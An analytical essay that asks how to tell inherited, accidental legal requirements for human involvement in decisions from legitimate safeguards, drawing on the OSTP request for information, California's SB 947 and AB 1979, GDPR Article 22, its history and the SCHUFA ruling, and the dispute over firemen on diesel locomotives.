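# Legal and political limits on AI decision-making: how to tell historical accidents from legitimate human oversight

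## The question and the terms it needs

A limit on AI decision-making is a law, regulation or political practice that stops an AI system from making a decision, or from making it without a human. Such limits exist in employment, medicine, lending, transport and government. Some are old and do not mention machines. Their drafters required a human because they could not imagine anything else doing the job. Legislators wrote others more recently with AI in mind.

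People disagree about the legal and political limits on AI decision-making. Some see them as leftovers from a time when only humans could decide, still in force because nobody has updated them. Others think they protect the people affected by decisions and keep power answerable, meaning that each decision has a party whom others can ask for reasons, blame and sanction. Both sides can point to rules that fit their description, so the question is how to tell which description fits a given rule.

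### The official form of the dispute

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) expressed the leftover view in a request for information published in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices. The office asked the public to name federal statutes, regulations and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment or adoption of AI. It argued that most federal rules predate modern AI and so "often rest on assumptions about human-operated systems".

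It named five such assumptions and did not claim that the list was complete. The first is that decisions have a rationale traceable to a human actor. The second is that legal responsibility falls on human actors, or on clearly identifiable points of decision inside an organization. The third is that operations need human oversight, review, intervention or continuous supervision. The fourth is that data rules can ignore the scale and reuse of data in AI training. The fifth is that regulators test and certify a fixed product or a human service, never a system that keeps learning. The office then sorted the resulting barriers into five categories.

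| Category | What the office means by it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A requirement such as mandatory human supervision does not fit how AI works, though the goal behind it is often still within reach | Flexible application, for instance through waivers and pilot programs |
| Structural incompatibility | A legal framework cannot work without a human actor, as when a statute names a human decision-maker | New legislation or a full revision of the rules |
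| Lack of regulatory clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but firms cannot tell how | Guidance, standards, stated enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself | None stated |
| Organizational factors | Staff skills, institutional capacity and "cultural acceptance" affect how agencies use the law, though they lie outside it | None stated; the office invited ideas |

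The office conceded that complete deregulation could not deliver the benefits of AI. It was especially interested in rules that serve important purposes but impose requirements AI systems cannot meet, and it objected mostly to the means these rules prescribe. TechNet (2025), a technology industry association, made the same complaint in its comments, arguing that the regulatory goal is often achievable but the prescribed process demands human action that software could easily replace.

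The request was also tied to plans to change the rules. The administration's AI Action Plan recommends that the federal budget office work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the White House went further in March 2026, proposing that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it. Read broadly, that principle calls most AI-specific limits into question. For example, dismissing a worker is lawful when a manager does it, so a special rule for dismissal by software would need to be justified.

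The request drew 793 comments. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research group in Washington, rejected the request's premise and urged the office to withdraw it. EPIC refused to treat existing laws as hindrances to AI when they protect the people AI affects. It argued that automated systems already produce opaque, inaccurate or biased results in housing, employment, public benefits, healthcare and criminal justice, and that the office had asked only which rules hinder AI, not which rules are missing. EPIC agreed that legislators passed many of the relevant laws without considering AI, but called this "an argument for more fulsome protections, not less".

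OSTP and EPIC hardly differ about the history. OSTP grants that many of the old rules have valid goals, and EPIC grants that the people who wrote them did not foresee AI, but the two draw opposite conclusions. Neither document does much to settle a particular case, because OSTP describes categories and cites almost no actual rules, while EPIC catalogs harms from AI without showing that a given requirement for human involvement prevents any of them.

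### What a limit can look like

Limits on AI decision-making include inherited rules and AI-specific rules. An inherited rule predates AI systems that could do the task, and it requires a human because no alternative came to mind. An AI-specific rule is meant to restrict automated or AI decisions. Both kinds come in several legal forms.

The most direct limit is a ban on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human has a meaningful part. A new example is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026) found no other US state with such a ban,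 though Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is a similar rule that is older and broader.

The same act also allows an employer to rely "primarily" on the system, provided that a person reviews its output. From July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the reviewer must corroborate the output with the information behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

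Other laws reserve a task for a licensed person or a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company). California's AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law assigns to a license holder (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). Prescribing drugs is one such function, though AI may still assist the doctor who prescribes.

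Some approval and liability rules presuppose a human without requiring one as a safeguard. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) gives the example of US pilot certification. A required member of a flight crew must carry a pilot's certificate and hold a medical certificate. Software cannot pass a medical examination, though nobody wrote the rule to exclude software. Similarly, where courts look for a human actor or an identifiable point of decision when assigning liability, a firm has a reason to keep a person in that role even if no statute requires it.

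Finally, political resistance can hold AI back without a law. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language article that draws on the Mercury News, reports that health workers' unions in California have objected to the way hospitals use algorithms. One of them, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, accuses the hospital group Kaiser of letting an algorithm recommend levels of care to mental health patients without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser's spokeswoman replied that clinicians make the care decisions there. This example isn't purely political, since the union also filed a formal complaint with state and federal authorities. A clearer example would be a hospital that shelved a lawful tool because its nurses refused to work with it. OSTP's phrase "cultural acceptance" describes the opposite of this resistance.

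### A human in the loop and human oversight

Many of these rules call for a human without making clear what the human is there to do. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose clarifying that role by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is a "human in the loop" if no decision takes effect until they act. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. A mandatory signature counts, however routine, because the process stops without it. A person is "on the loop" if the decision goes through by default and they can only prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare this role to a switch. The difference is easy to miss on an older scale of automation, where the two roles are only one level apart. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

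Human oversight is monitoring by a person who is prepared and able to intervene to reduce an AI system's risks, so access to a switch is not enough. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes among the requirements for oversight what it calls causal power, the ability to intervene in a way that changes what the system does. The overseer need not be the person who uses the system.

Human oversight and having a human in the loop can each exist without the other. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. Baum and Laux describe the opposite case, in which a safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots through a dashboard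 and camera feeds. The robots pick items without waiting for permission, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. If the operator is properly trained and the controls work, the operator oversees the robots without being in the loop.

One person can also hold both roles. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe the work itself as an inner layer and oversight as an outer layer, in which people monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. The same person may act in both. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, make this common because they ask their users for approval as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Baum and Laux see a drawback in combining the roles, because someone who has to act for the process to run at all may lose the distance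 needed to judge it.

They also conclude that a rule against "solely" automated decisions, as worded, depends on whether a human is present, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. A well-prepared person who can intervene may therefore protect people better than a bored one who must approve each decision. This argument rests on definitions, and experiments are needed to show how often it holds in practice. Baum and Laux say that there is no settled threshold for "safe enough".

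California's new laws illustrate the distinction. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* presents SB 947 as a guarantee of human oversight, but the bill's duty to corroborate is a gate, though one with a real evidentiary check. AB 1979 keeps clinicians at the gate and requires employers to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. Newsom signed AB 1979 but on the same day vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override an algorithm, as Azra Bihorac recounts in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He praised the vetoed bill's aims and asked legislators to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). For now, clinicians have a right to disagree with the software but lack the added protection that AB 2575 would have addressed.

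### Where a rule came from and what it does now

Asking whether a rule is an accident or a protection combines two questions. The historical question is whether the people who wrote the rule chose a human over an automated alternative or had no alternative in mind. The present-day question is whether the rule now prevents harm or keeps anyone answerable. The answers can vary independently, so there are four possible combinations.

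A rule can be accidental in origin and useless today. US safety standards require light vehicles to have brakes operated by a foot control, an example Fruits and colleagues also use. This makes sense when there is a driver on board, but in a driverless car the pedal adds nothing to safety, and a test of how well the car stops would be a better requirement.

A rule can also be accidental in origin and still protect people. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders who refuse credit must give specific reasons. The rule predates machine-learning models that cannot readily supply such reasons, and in 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator declined to excuse lenders who use them. Fruits and colleagues class this as a mismatch, because stating reasons does not in itself make approval rates fairer between groups. But they judge the rule against only one goal. An applicant who learns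 that she was refused because of an old debt can dispute the debt or pay it off, which is as useful to her when a neural network made the decision as when a loan officer did.

SB 947 is a deliberate rule with a protective aim. Its sponsors wanted to prevent abuses of workplace AI, but nobody can know whether it succeeds before it takes effect in July 2027. As an example of a deliberate rule that merely obstructs, OSTP cited guidance that keeps federal employees from using AI on their work computers "for reasonable use cases". An agency worried about confidential data might well dispute that those uses are reasonable. The example is also more about using a tool than making decisions.

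A rule's origin therefore does not show whether the rule is worth having, even if it was adopted deliberately. The same text can also have different effects in different cases. The requirement that pilots hold a medical certificate, for example, still protects passengers whenever a human flies the plane.

### Legitimacy and the collective good

Once we know what a rule does, we can still judge it by two standards. One is the collective good, which is the balance of benefits and costs across everyone the rule affects. Fruits and colleagues apply only this standard. They argue that regulators should correct demonstrated market failures, with tools that suit the failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs.

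Legitimacy is the property that gives a decision or institution the right to rule, as distinct from the quality of its results. The winner of a fair election may govern badly and still hold office by right, while a more capable rival who seized the office would have no such right. Social scientists also use the word to mean that people accept an authority. EPIC's remark that Americans have repeatedly called for more regulation of AI is evidence about acceptance, not about a right to rule.

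A change can serve the collective good and still lack legitimacy. Suppose a statute assigns benefit claims to a human official, but software could decide them faster and with fewer mistakes. An agency that quietly handed the claims to the software might leave nearly everyone better off, but it would be overriding Congress's decision to give them to the official. OSTP acknowledged this constraint when it wrote that structural incompatibility may require legislation. EPIC nonetheless accused the office of intending to abuse its power and undermine the rule of law. That charge goes beyond the evidence in the request, in which OSTP asked about lawful waivers and statutory amendments. EPIC's related concern that loosening rules after the fact penalizes firms that spent money to comply is harder to dismiss.

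The reverse also happens. A legislature may openly debate and properly pass a requirement for human review, then discover that the reviewers introduce more errors than they catch. People are still obliged to obey the law until the legislature repeals it, even though it makes them worse off.

Legitimacy also applies to individual decisions. A worker may accept that the law behind her dismissal is valid, and even that the software's assessment of her was correct, and still object that no one with authority over her made the decision. A cost-benefit test will miss that objection unless someone deliberately includes it.

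### The order of the tests

The first step is to study a rule's history, because checking whether the rule works requires knowing what it was for. The historical record can show whether the rule's drafters considered an automated alternative, but not whether the rule should be kept.

The next test is whether the required human makes decisions more accurate or fairer than the system alone would. Experiments and field data can answer this for a particular task and system, though the answer may no longer hold when the system improves. If the human doesn't make decisions more accurate, a rule defended only on accuracy loses its justification. Other reasons have to be judged by argument, such as the claim that a person facing dismissal or prison should have a human who is accountable for the decision. If those reasons are sound, they can justify requiring a human even when the machine makes better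 decisions.

The next consideration is who gains or keeps power under a rule. A union federation sponsored SB 947, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reports. Both groups had something to gain, but that does not discredit the law. Asking who benefits can expose capture, in which a rule is shaped at the public's expense to serve the group it regulates or protects from competition. It can also show that requiring human involvement keeps power from becoming concentrated in fewer hands.

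The burden of proof comes last because the evidence on many rules will still be thin at that point. Fruits and colleagues would have regulators wait for evidence of actual harm before writing prescriptive rules for AI, while EPIC would keep existing protections in place. Who must prove their case determines whether a rule stays in force while evidence is lacking.

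## Tracing where a rule came from and why it has lasted

Committee reports, drafts and speeches often show why a rule was adopted, but there is usually no record of why it has lasted, because nobody has to explain leaving a law alone. Economists and political scientists have described several ways a rule can outlast its original purpose.

### How a rule outlives its reason

Path dependence means that an arrangement persists because earlier choices made it hard to change, whether or not it is still the best one. The standard example comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s. He argued that typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. Each new typist and each new machine made switching harder for everyone else, even after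 engineers had solved the jamming problem that, on David's account, had led to the layout.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was little good evidence that the rival keyboard layout was better, and that its inventor was involved in some of the tests. Their objection also applies to laws. A rule that is hard to change may also be a good one, so proof of lock-in is not proof that a better rule is available.

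In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A firm that sticks with a bad method loses customers to competitors, a pressure that legislatures don't face. It is also hard to tell which law caused which result, politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, and constitutions deliberately make many rules hard to change.

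A requirement for a human signature might become harder to remove over time. Agencies may write job descriptions around it, insurers may set premiums on the assumption that a named person is responsible, and courts may develop case law about what the signatory should have checked. Anyone who wants to remove the signature then has to redo all of that, even if the signature itself has become pointless.

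Other rules last because a group depends on them for its income. Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why such groups tend to win. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers a dollar a year each and passes the money to 10,000 workers. Each worker gains $10,000 a year and has a strong reason to organize, while each consumer loses too little to bother fighting the rule. George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries typically seek regulation out and get it designed for their own benefit.

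A rule can also survive through legislative inertia, even when nobody benefits from it. Repealing a US statute takes the same steps as passing one: committee time, a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi worried that many statutes no longer had enough support to pass again, yet stayed in force because nobody could assemble a majority to repeal them. The foot-brake rule for light vehicles looks like an example, since nobody's income depends on defending it and there was no reason to object to it until driverless cars arrived.

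Reactions to a proposed repeal can help tell these explanations apart. If the rule lasted through inertia, hardly anyone will defend it. If it lasted because of path dependence, its defenders will argue that switching would be expensive or disruptive. If it lasted because of organized beneficiaries, its defenders will be people who earn money from it, though they will probably give safety as their reason.

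### A test for capture

Capture, in which a rule serves insiders at the public's expense, is hard to prove from motives because nearly everyone who lobbies for a rule says it protects the public. The rule's boundaries are better evidence, including the tasks it covers, the cases it exempts and the qualifications it requires of the human.

A protective rule applies where mistakes are likely and would do serious harm, and it relaxes elsewhere. The scope of a captured rule depends instead on the incomes of the people paid to do the task it reserves, so it covers well-paid work even when little can go wrong and leaves out dangerous work that earns them nothing. A worker facing dismissal also has an income at risk, but a rule against wrongful dismissal is still protective, because wrongly losing that income is the harm it is supposed to prevent.

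Stigler's article compares the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were a new competitor to the railroads. States set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail journeys were too long for trucks to take much business from trains. Both patterns suggest pressure from interest groups. But states with better highways also allowed heavier trucks, which suggests that the need to protect roads shaped the limits too.

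Rules often have both principled and self-interested supporters. Bruce Yandle (1983) named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, after two groups that favored bans on Sunday liquor sales. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers sold the most when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits don't refute the Baptists' argument, so a rule with both kinds of supporter may still be worth having.

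The test works best when a task is lucrative but not dangerous, or the reverse. Surgery is both lucrative and dangerous, so a rule that reserves it for surgeons fits either explanation. If the profession also insists on approving every routine repeat prescription for a fee, capture becomes more plausible.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

US railroads had a long dispute over requiring a worker whose main task had disappeared. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire, kept up the boiler pressure, and helped the engineer watch for signals. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but in 1937, when they were still rare, the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on nearly all of them. The agreement exempted small engines, with less than 90,000 pounds on the driving wheels. By the late 1950s diesels had replaced steam almost everywhere, and the railroads wanted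 to remove the firemen.

In February 1962, a presidential commission with equal numbers of members from the railroads, the unions and the public recommended that the railroads phase out firemen on diesels in freight and yard service. The unions refused, a national strike loomed, and in August 1963 Congress imposed binding arbitration for the first time in peacetime. That November the arbitrators allowed the railroads to do without firemen on up to 90 percent of freight and yard crews. Local union officials could choose the 10 percent that would keep them.

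The 1937 agreement does badly on the capture test. A brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could serve as a second lookout, yet the railroad still had to supply a fireman, so the requirement was tied more closely to the job title than to the danger. But the union's safety argument had some force. The dispute left out passenger trains, where an engineer without a fireman would often have been alone in the cab, and the arbitrators' 10 percent allowed for other runs where a second lookout might matter.

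The arbitrators dealt with the firemen's incomes separately. Firemen with ten or more years of service could stay until they retired or left. The railroads could move those with two to ten years to comparable jobs, and could dismiss newer ones with severance pay. Long-serving firemen therefore kept their wages without anyone having to claim that every freight train needed a fireman.

Both sides knew about diesels when they signed the 1937 agreement, so it was not an inherited rule. Some states did have inherited rules, the "full-crew" laws from the steam era. Arkansas had passed laws in 1907 and 1913 that required a fireman on many trains, and it still enforced them after the arbitration. A federal trial court found that they did little for safety, but the US Supreme Court upheld them in 1968 because it thought that weighing conflicting safety evidence was the legislature's job. The 1907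 law exempted railroads with less than 50 miles of line. The reason for the exemption is unclear, since short lines may have run slower trains but were also the companies least able to afford the extra wages.

### The origins of Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, dates back to a French scandal over a government database. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a project called SAFARI, which planned to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifying number. The outcry led to a law on computing and civil liberties.

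The legal scholar Christian Djeffal (2020) traced the French ban from draft to law in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's 1976 draft barred fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the ban to private companies and barred judges from using even software that only supported a decision. The final law, passed in January 1978, covered decisions that involved an assessment of human behavior, where the computer had produced a profile of the person.

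A 1977 Senate report recorded the legislators' reasons. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they granted that human decisions might be "fallible". They also predicted a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision required interpreting the law. Djeffal notes that these worries were more about a future scenario than any existing system. That scenario had arrived by 2016, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community.

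So the French legislators imagined an automated alternative before it was practical, rejected it, and chose to require a human instead. They were not following a European consensus either. The early data protection laws of Hesse and of West Germany had no such provision, and neither did the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, took up the French idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. Like the French text, the draft rule was a general prohibition. The European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, and its amendments added exceptions and a right to learn about and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavorable result. The Commission's amended 1992 proposal set out a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a list of exceptions. National governments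 reportedly disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. The 1995 directive kept the structure of a right with exceptions.

In the papers behind these drafts, Djeffal found two arguments from the Commission. The first was that a person loses power when a large institution judges them solely by their "data shadow", because they can no longer influence the decision. The second was that computers appear objective, so the Commission feared that a human decision-maker would give too much weight to a result from sophisticated software and abdicate responsibility. It wrote that this "may become a major problem in future", which Djeffal reads as an admission that it was not yet a problem.

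The Commission's second argument does not fit the rule, because it concerns people who defer to a machine, a tendency now known as automation bias, while the rule covered only decisions made without a human. The French ban on decision support for judges would have addressed this problem directly. The EU drafters adopted the milder half of the French law, so their rule largely did not cover people who defer to a machine.

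The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The consent exception is new, and the Commission had ruled it out in the 1990s. Its argument about power suggests a reason, since someone who badly needs a loan is in a poor position to refuse the lender's terms.

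Similar rules now exist in many countries, but that is weak evidence of their merit. The 1995 directive required EU members to adopt the rule, and several countries outside the EU have data protection laws with related provisions. A few legislatures that reached the same conclusion independently would be stronger evidence than many that borrowed from one source.

### Article 22 in the courts and under revision

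The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on Article 22 until December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that lenders almost always refuse applicants with a poor score.

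The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the company that could explain it would owe applicants nothing under Article 22. The ruling brings the law closer to addressing the Commission's worry about people deferring to machines. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether it was a prohibition or a right that people had to claim.

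The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, an organization may fully automate other significant decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations, and enables them to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. For most decisions, the law therefore no longer requires human involvement beforehand, but people can request it afterwards.

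The Commission proposed a smaller change for the EU in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to November 19, 2025. The package would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed, much like the present exceptions. The main difference is that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

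EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, EDRi argued that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The second objection is more serious. A person could nearly always replace the software at some cost, so if the availability of a human no longer counts against necessity, the test would rule out far fewer automated decisions.

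The proposal now depends on the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and on the European Parliament. The Council's first draft, from February 2026, would have deleted the Commission's change and left fully automated decisions prohibited as before, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on the German news site Netzpolitik. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note by the government then chairing the talks, listed the GDPR amendments still under discussion, none of which concerned automated decisions. The note also argued that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles.

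The Council announced its agreed position on October 21, 2026. Neither the summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions any change to Article 22. The Council would most likely leave the article as it is, but this is an inference from earlier drafts and the lack of any mention in these summaries. The drafts are an imperfect guide because the Council changed its position on other parts of the GDPR between June and October. The authoritative text is Council document ST 14756/26, which White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* links to as the agreed mandate.

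Parliament had not adopted its own position when the Council announced its agreement, and negotiations cannot start until it does. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the privacy group noyb, most members of the center-right European People's Party have favored looser digital rules, while center-left members have tried to keep the status quo. Parliament could therefore still revive the Commission's version. For now, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force, with the interpretation the Court of Justice gave it in 2023.

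### When the beneficiaries want repeal

Stigler and Olson wrote mostly about groups that gain from having a rule, but their reasoning also applies to groups that gain from removing one, such as AI developers. Each developer stands to gain a great deal from looser rules, while the harm from a few more wrong decisions is spread across a very large public. A request for repeal therefore deserves the same check as a rule, which is whether the boundaries of the proposed exemption follow the stakes and the risk of error or the revenues of the people asking for it.

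The Digital Omnibus is a test case, though it concerns the data AI uses, not who makes decisions. The Council's October text includes a new Article 88bis. The Paypers reports that companies training or using AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they would not need consent. The exemption depends on the technology used, whatever the purpose. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, complained in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent.

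Schrems is a campaigner, and his description may be exaggerated. The article refers to people's existing right to object and firms' existing duty to take protective measures, although critics point out that both would apply anyway. But the Council had raised a similar concern in its June note. It declined to pursue an earlier version of the article, partly because several governments wanted to keep the GDPR neutral between technologies and because AI-specific conditions could look like a special regime. An exemption that covers both harmless and harmful uses as long as they involve AI is based more on the boundaries of the industry than on risk.

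It is harder to establish whether the industry caused the change. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July 2026, and more than 50 academics signed an open letter asking it to step aside from digital and tax matters. One signatory, Benedetta Brevini, spoke of "state capture". The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* reports that two companies, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40 percent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024. In September noyb obtained a leaked draft in which the Irish presidency appeared to go further on AI training than the Commission had.

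Scott (2026) defended Ireland in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set*, arguing that a country that chairs the Council inherits priorities the EU institutions have already set. He added that nobody asked France, the EU's largest agricultural producer, to step aside when it chaired talks on farm policy in 2022. But Scott wrote in July, before the leak, so he could not address a draft that went beyond the inherited proposal. The majority of governments also had to agree to the final text, and Irish tax revenue can't explain why Germany was among those that supported it.

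A looser contract exception in Article 22 would mainly help lenders, insurers, online platforms and others that make many decisions about customers, as well as the companies that sell them software. The current article applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so its limits depend on the stakes, and a very accurate system faces the same restriction as a poor one. The Commission's amendment would keep the threshold for stakes without adding one for accuracy. On this test neither version looks captured, though the amendment offers more to firms that want to save on staff than to the people they assess.

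### What the stated reasons can settle

The history of Article 22 is unusually well documented, but scholars disagree about how much it explains. The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), found that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right, clearly justified it or specified where it should apply. Djeffal, writing in the same year, treats the history from 1978 onward as a continuous conversation between legislatures, with recurring themes of responsibility, human influence and the false authority of computers.

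Djeffal shows that legislators recorded their reasons for Article 22, which is enough to refute the claim that it is an accident. Huq wants something different, a justification that would tell a court which decisions need a human and what the human must do. The French and EU documents don't provide one. If the worry is that decision-makers will avoid responsibility, naming an accountable executive might do as well as having a clerk review each case. If the worry is that people cannot influence a decision about them, a hearing matters more than a human signature. If the worry is that people trust computers too much, adding a reviewer who shares that trust doesn't help.

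The repeated redrafting strengthens Huq's complaint. France's ban applied to decisions that assessed human behavior. The 1995 directive covered automated evaluations of a person, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR dropped that restriction to cover any solely automated decision with a significant effect, and added the exception for consent. Legislators at each stage kept the core idea but changed its scope, and no single argument accounts for all the versions. Djeffal's history is still useful for evaluating the rule because it identifies the harms to look for. One can check whether people in countries with the rule have more influence over decisions, or whether officials there take more responsibility.

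### From a rule's origin to its worth

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim or practice solely by where it came from. People on both sides of the argument about AI commit it. Some conclude that a rule is obsolete because the people who wrote it had never heard of machine learning, while others conclude that Article 22 works because French senators worried about responsibility in 1977. But a rule can still do some good after its main purpose has gone, as when a locomotive fireman with no fire to tend still watched for signals, and good intentions often produce useless procedures.

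Even so, history can properly count against a rule, for instance when people defend the rule by deferring to those who wrote it. *The Thing* (Chesterton, 1929) gives the best-known version of this defense, advising reformers not to clear away a fence across a road until they know why someone put it there. This is good advice, but it only requires reformers to investigate. If they find that the rule's authors never considered an automated alternative, there is no judgment about it to defer to, and the rule needs another defense. Article 22 can still be defended this way because the people who devised its rule in the 1970s did consider automated decisions, though it is unclear how much weight their foresight deserves.

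History also matters when it shows that a rule's main purpose has gone. A diesel locomotive has no fire to tend, so anyone reviewing a rule that requires a fireman has to check what else the fireman does. The commission and the arbitrators asked about lookouts before agreeing that most firemen could go.

In some cases, a rule's origin decides whether it is legally valid. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote away from people convicted of certain minor crimes. The delegates who wrote it had meant to disenfranchise Black citizens, and it still had that effect. The court left open whether Alabama could validly adopt the same provision today for other reasons. It objected to the rule's legitimacy, without weighing the rule's harms against its benefits. Evidence of capture can also undermine a rule's legitimacy,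 but it is usually weaker, because a rule that a profession lobbied for may still protect the profession's clients.

Long survival is some evidence that an arrangement is good where bad ones tend to die out. A bridge design that has lasted a century is probably sound, because bad bridges fall down. Defenders of old rules sometimes make the same argument for laws, but bad laws seldom fail so visibly, and the lack of competition that Pierson describes leaves legislatures under little pressure to replace them. Firemen rode on diesel freight trains for more than 25 years after the 1937 agreement.

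How a rule survived matters more than how long it survived. If legislators reopened it, heard from its opponents and kept it, their decision gives it some support. Article 22 has gone through this process more than once, in the 1990s, in 2016 and again since the Commission's 2025 proposal. But the EU had the rule for 28 years before its top court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case. A rule that rarely stops anyone attracts little opposition, so it can last a long time without evidence that it does much good.

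### California's ban on firing by software alone

The argument that a rule is left over from a time before automation fails for the newest rules. When Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, employers already had software that could recommend whom to dismiss, and the bill's sponsors wanted to stop them from relying on it alone. California is also home to many of the companies that build such systems. Its legislators can hardly have overlooked this software, since it was the reason for the bill.

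Legislators had also considered a different version. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, which he thought too broad, partly because it would have made businesses give notice even when they used innocuous tools. A year later he accepted a new bill, SB 947. Opponents can still argue that it is expensive, ineffective or a favor to the union federation that sponsored it. But to show that the legislators made a mistake, they need evidence about what the law does, and the fact that most employment law predates AI doesn't provide it.

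SB 947 does fairly well on the capture test. It covers discipline and dismissal, where an error can take away someone's livelihood. To catch errors, it requires a reviewer to corroborate the software's output. Managers and personnel staff are paid to do this work, and they were not the bill's main champions. The union federation gained protection for its members against wrongful decisions, which fits the law's stated purpose. But like Article 22, the law makes no allowance for a system that has proved more accurate than the managers.

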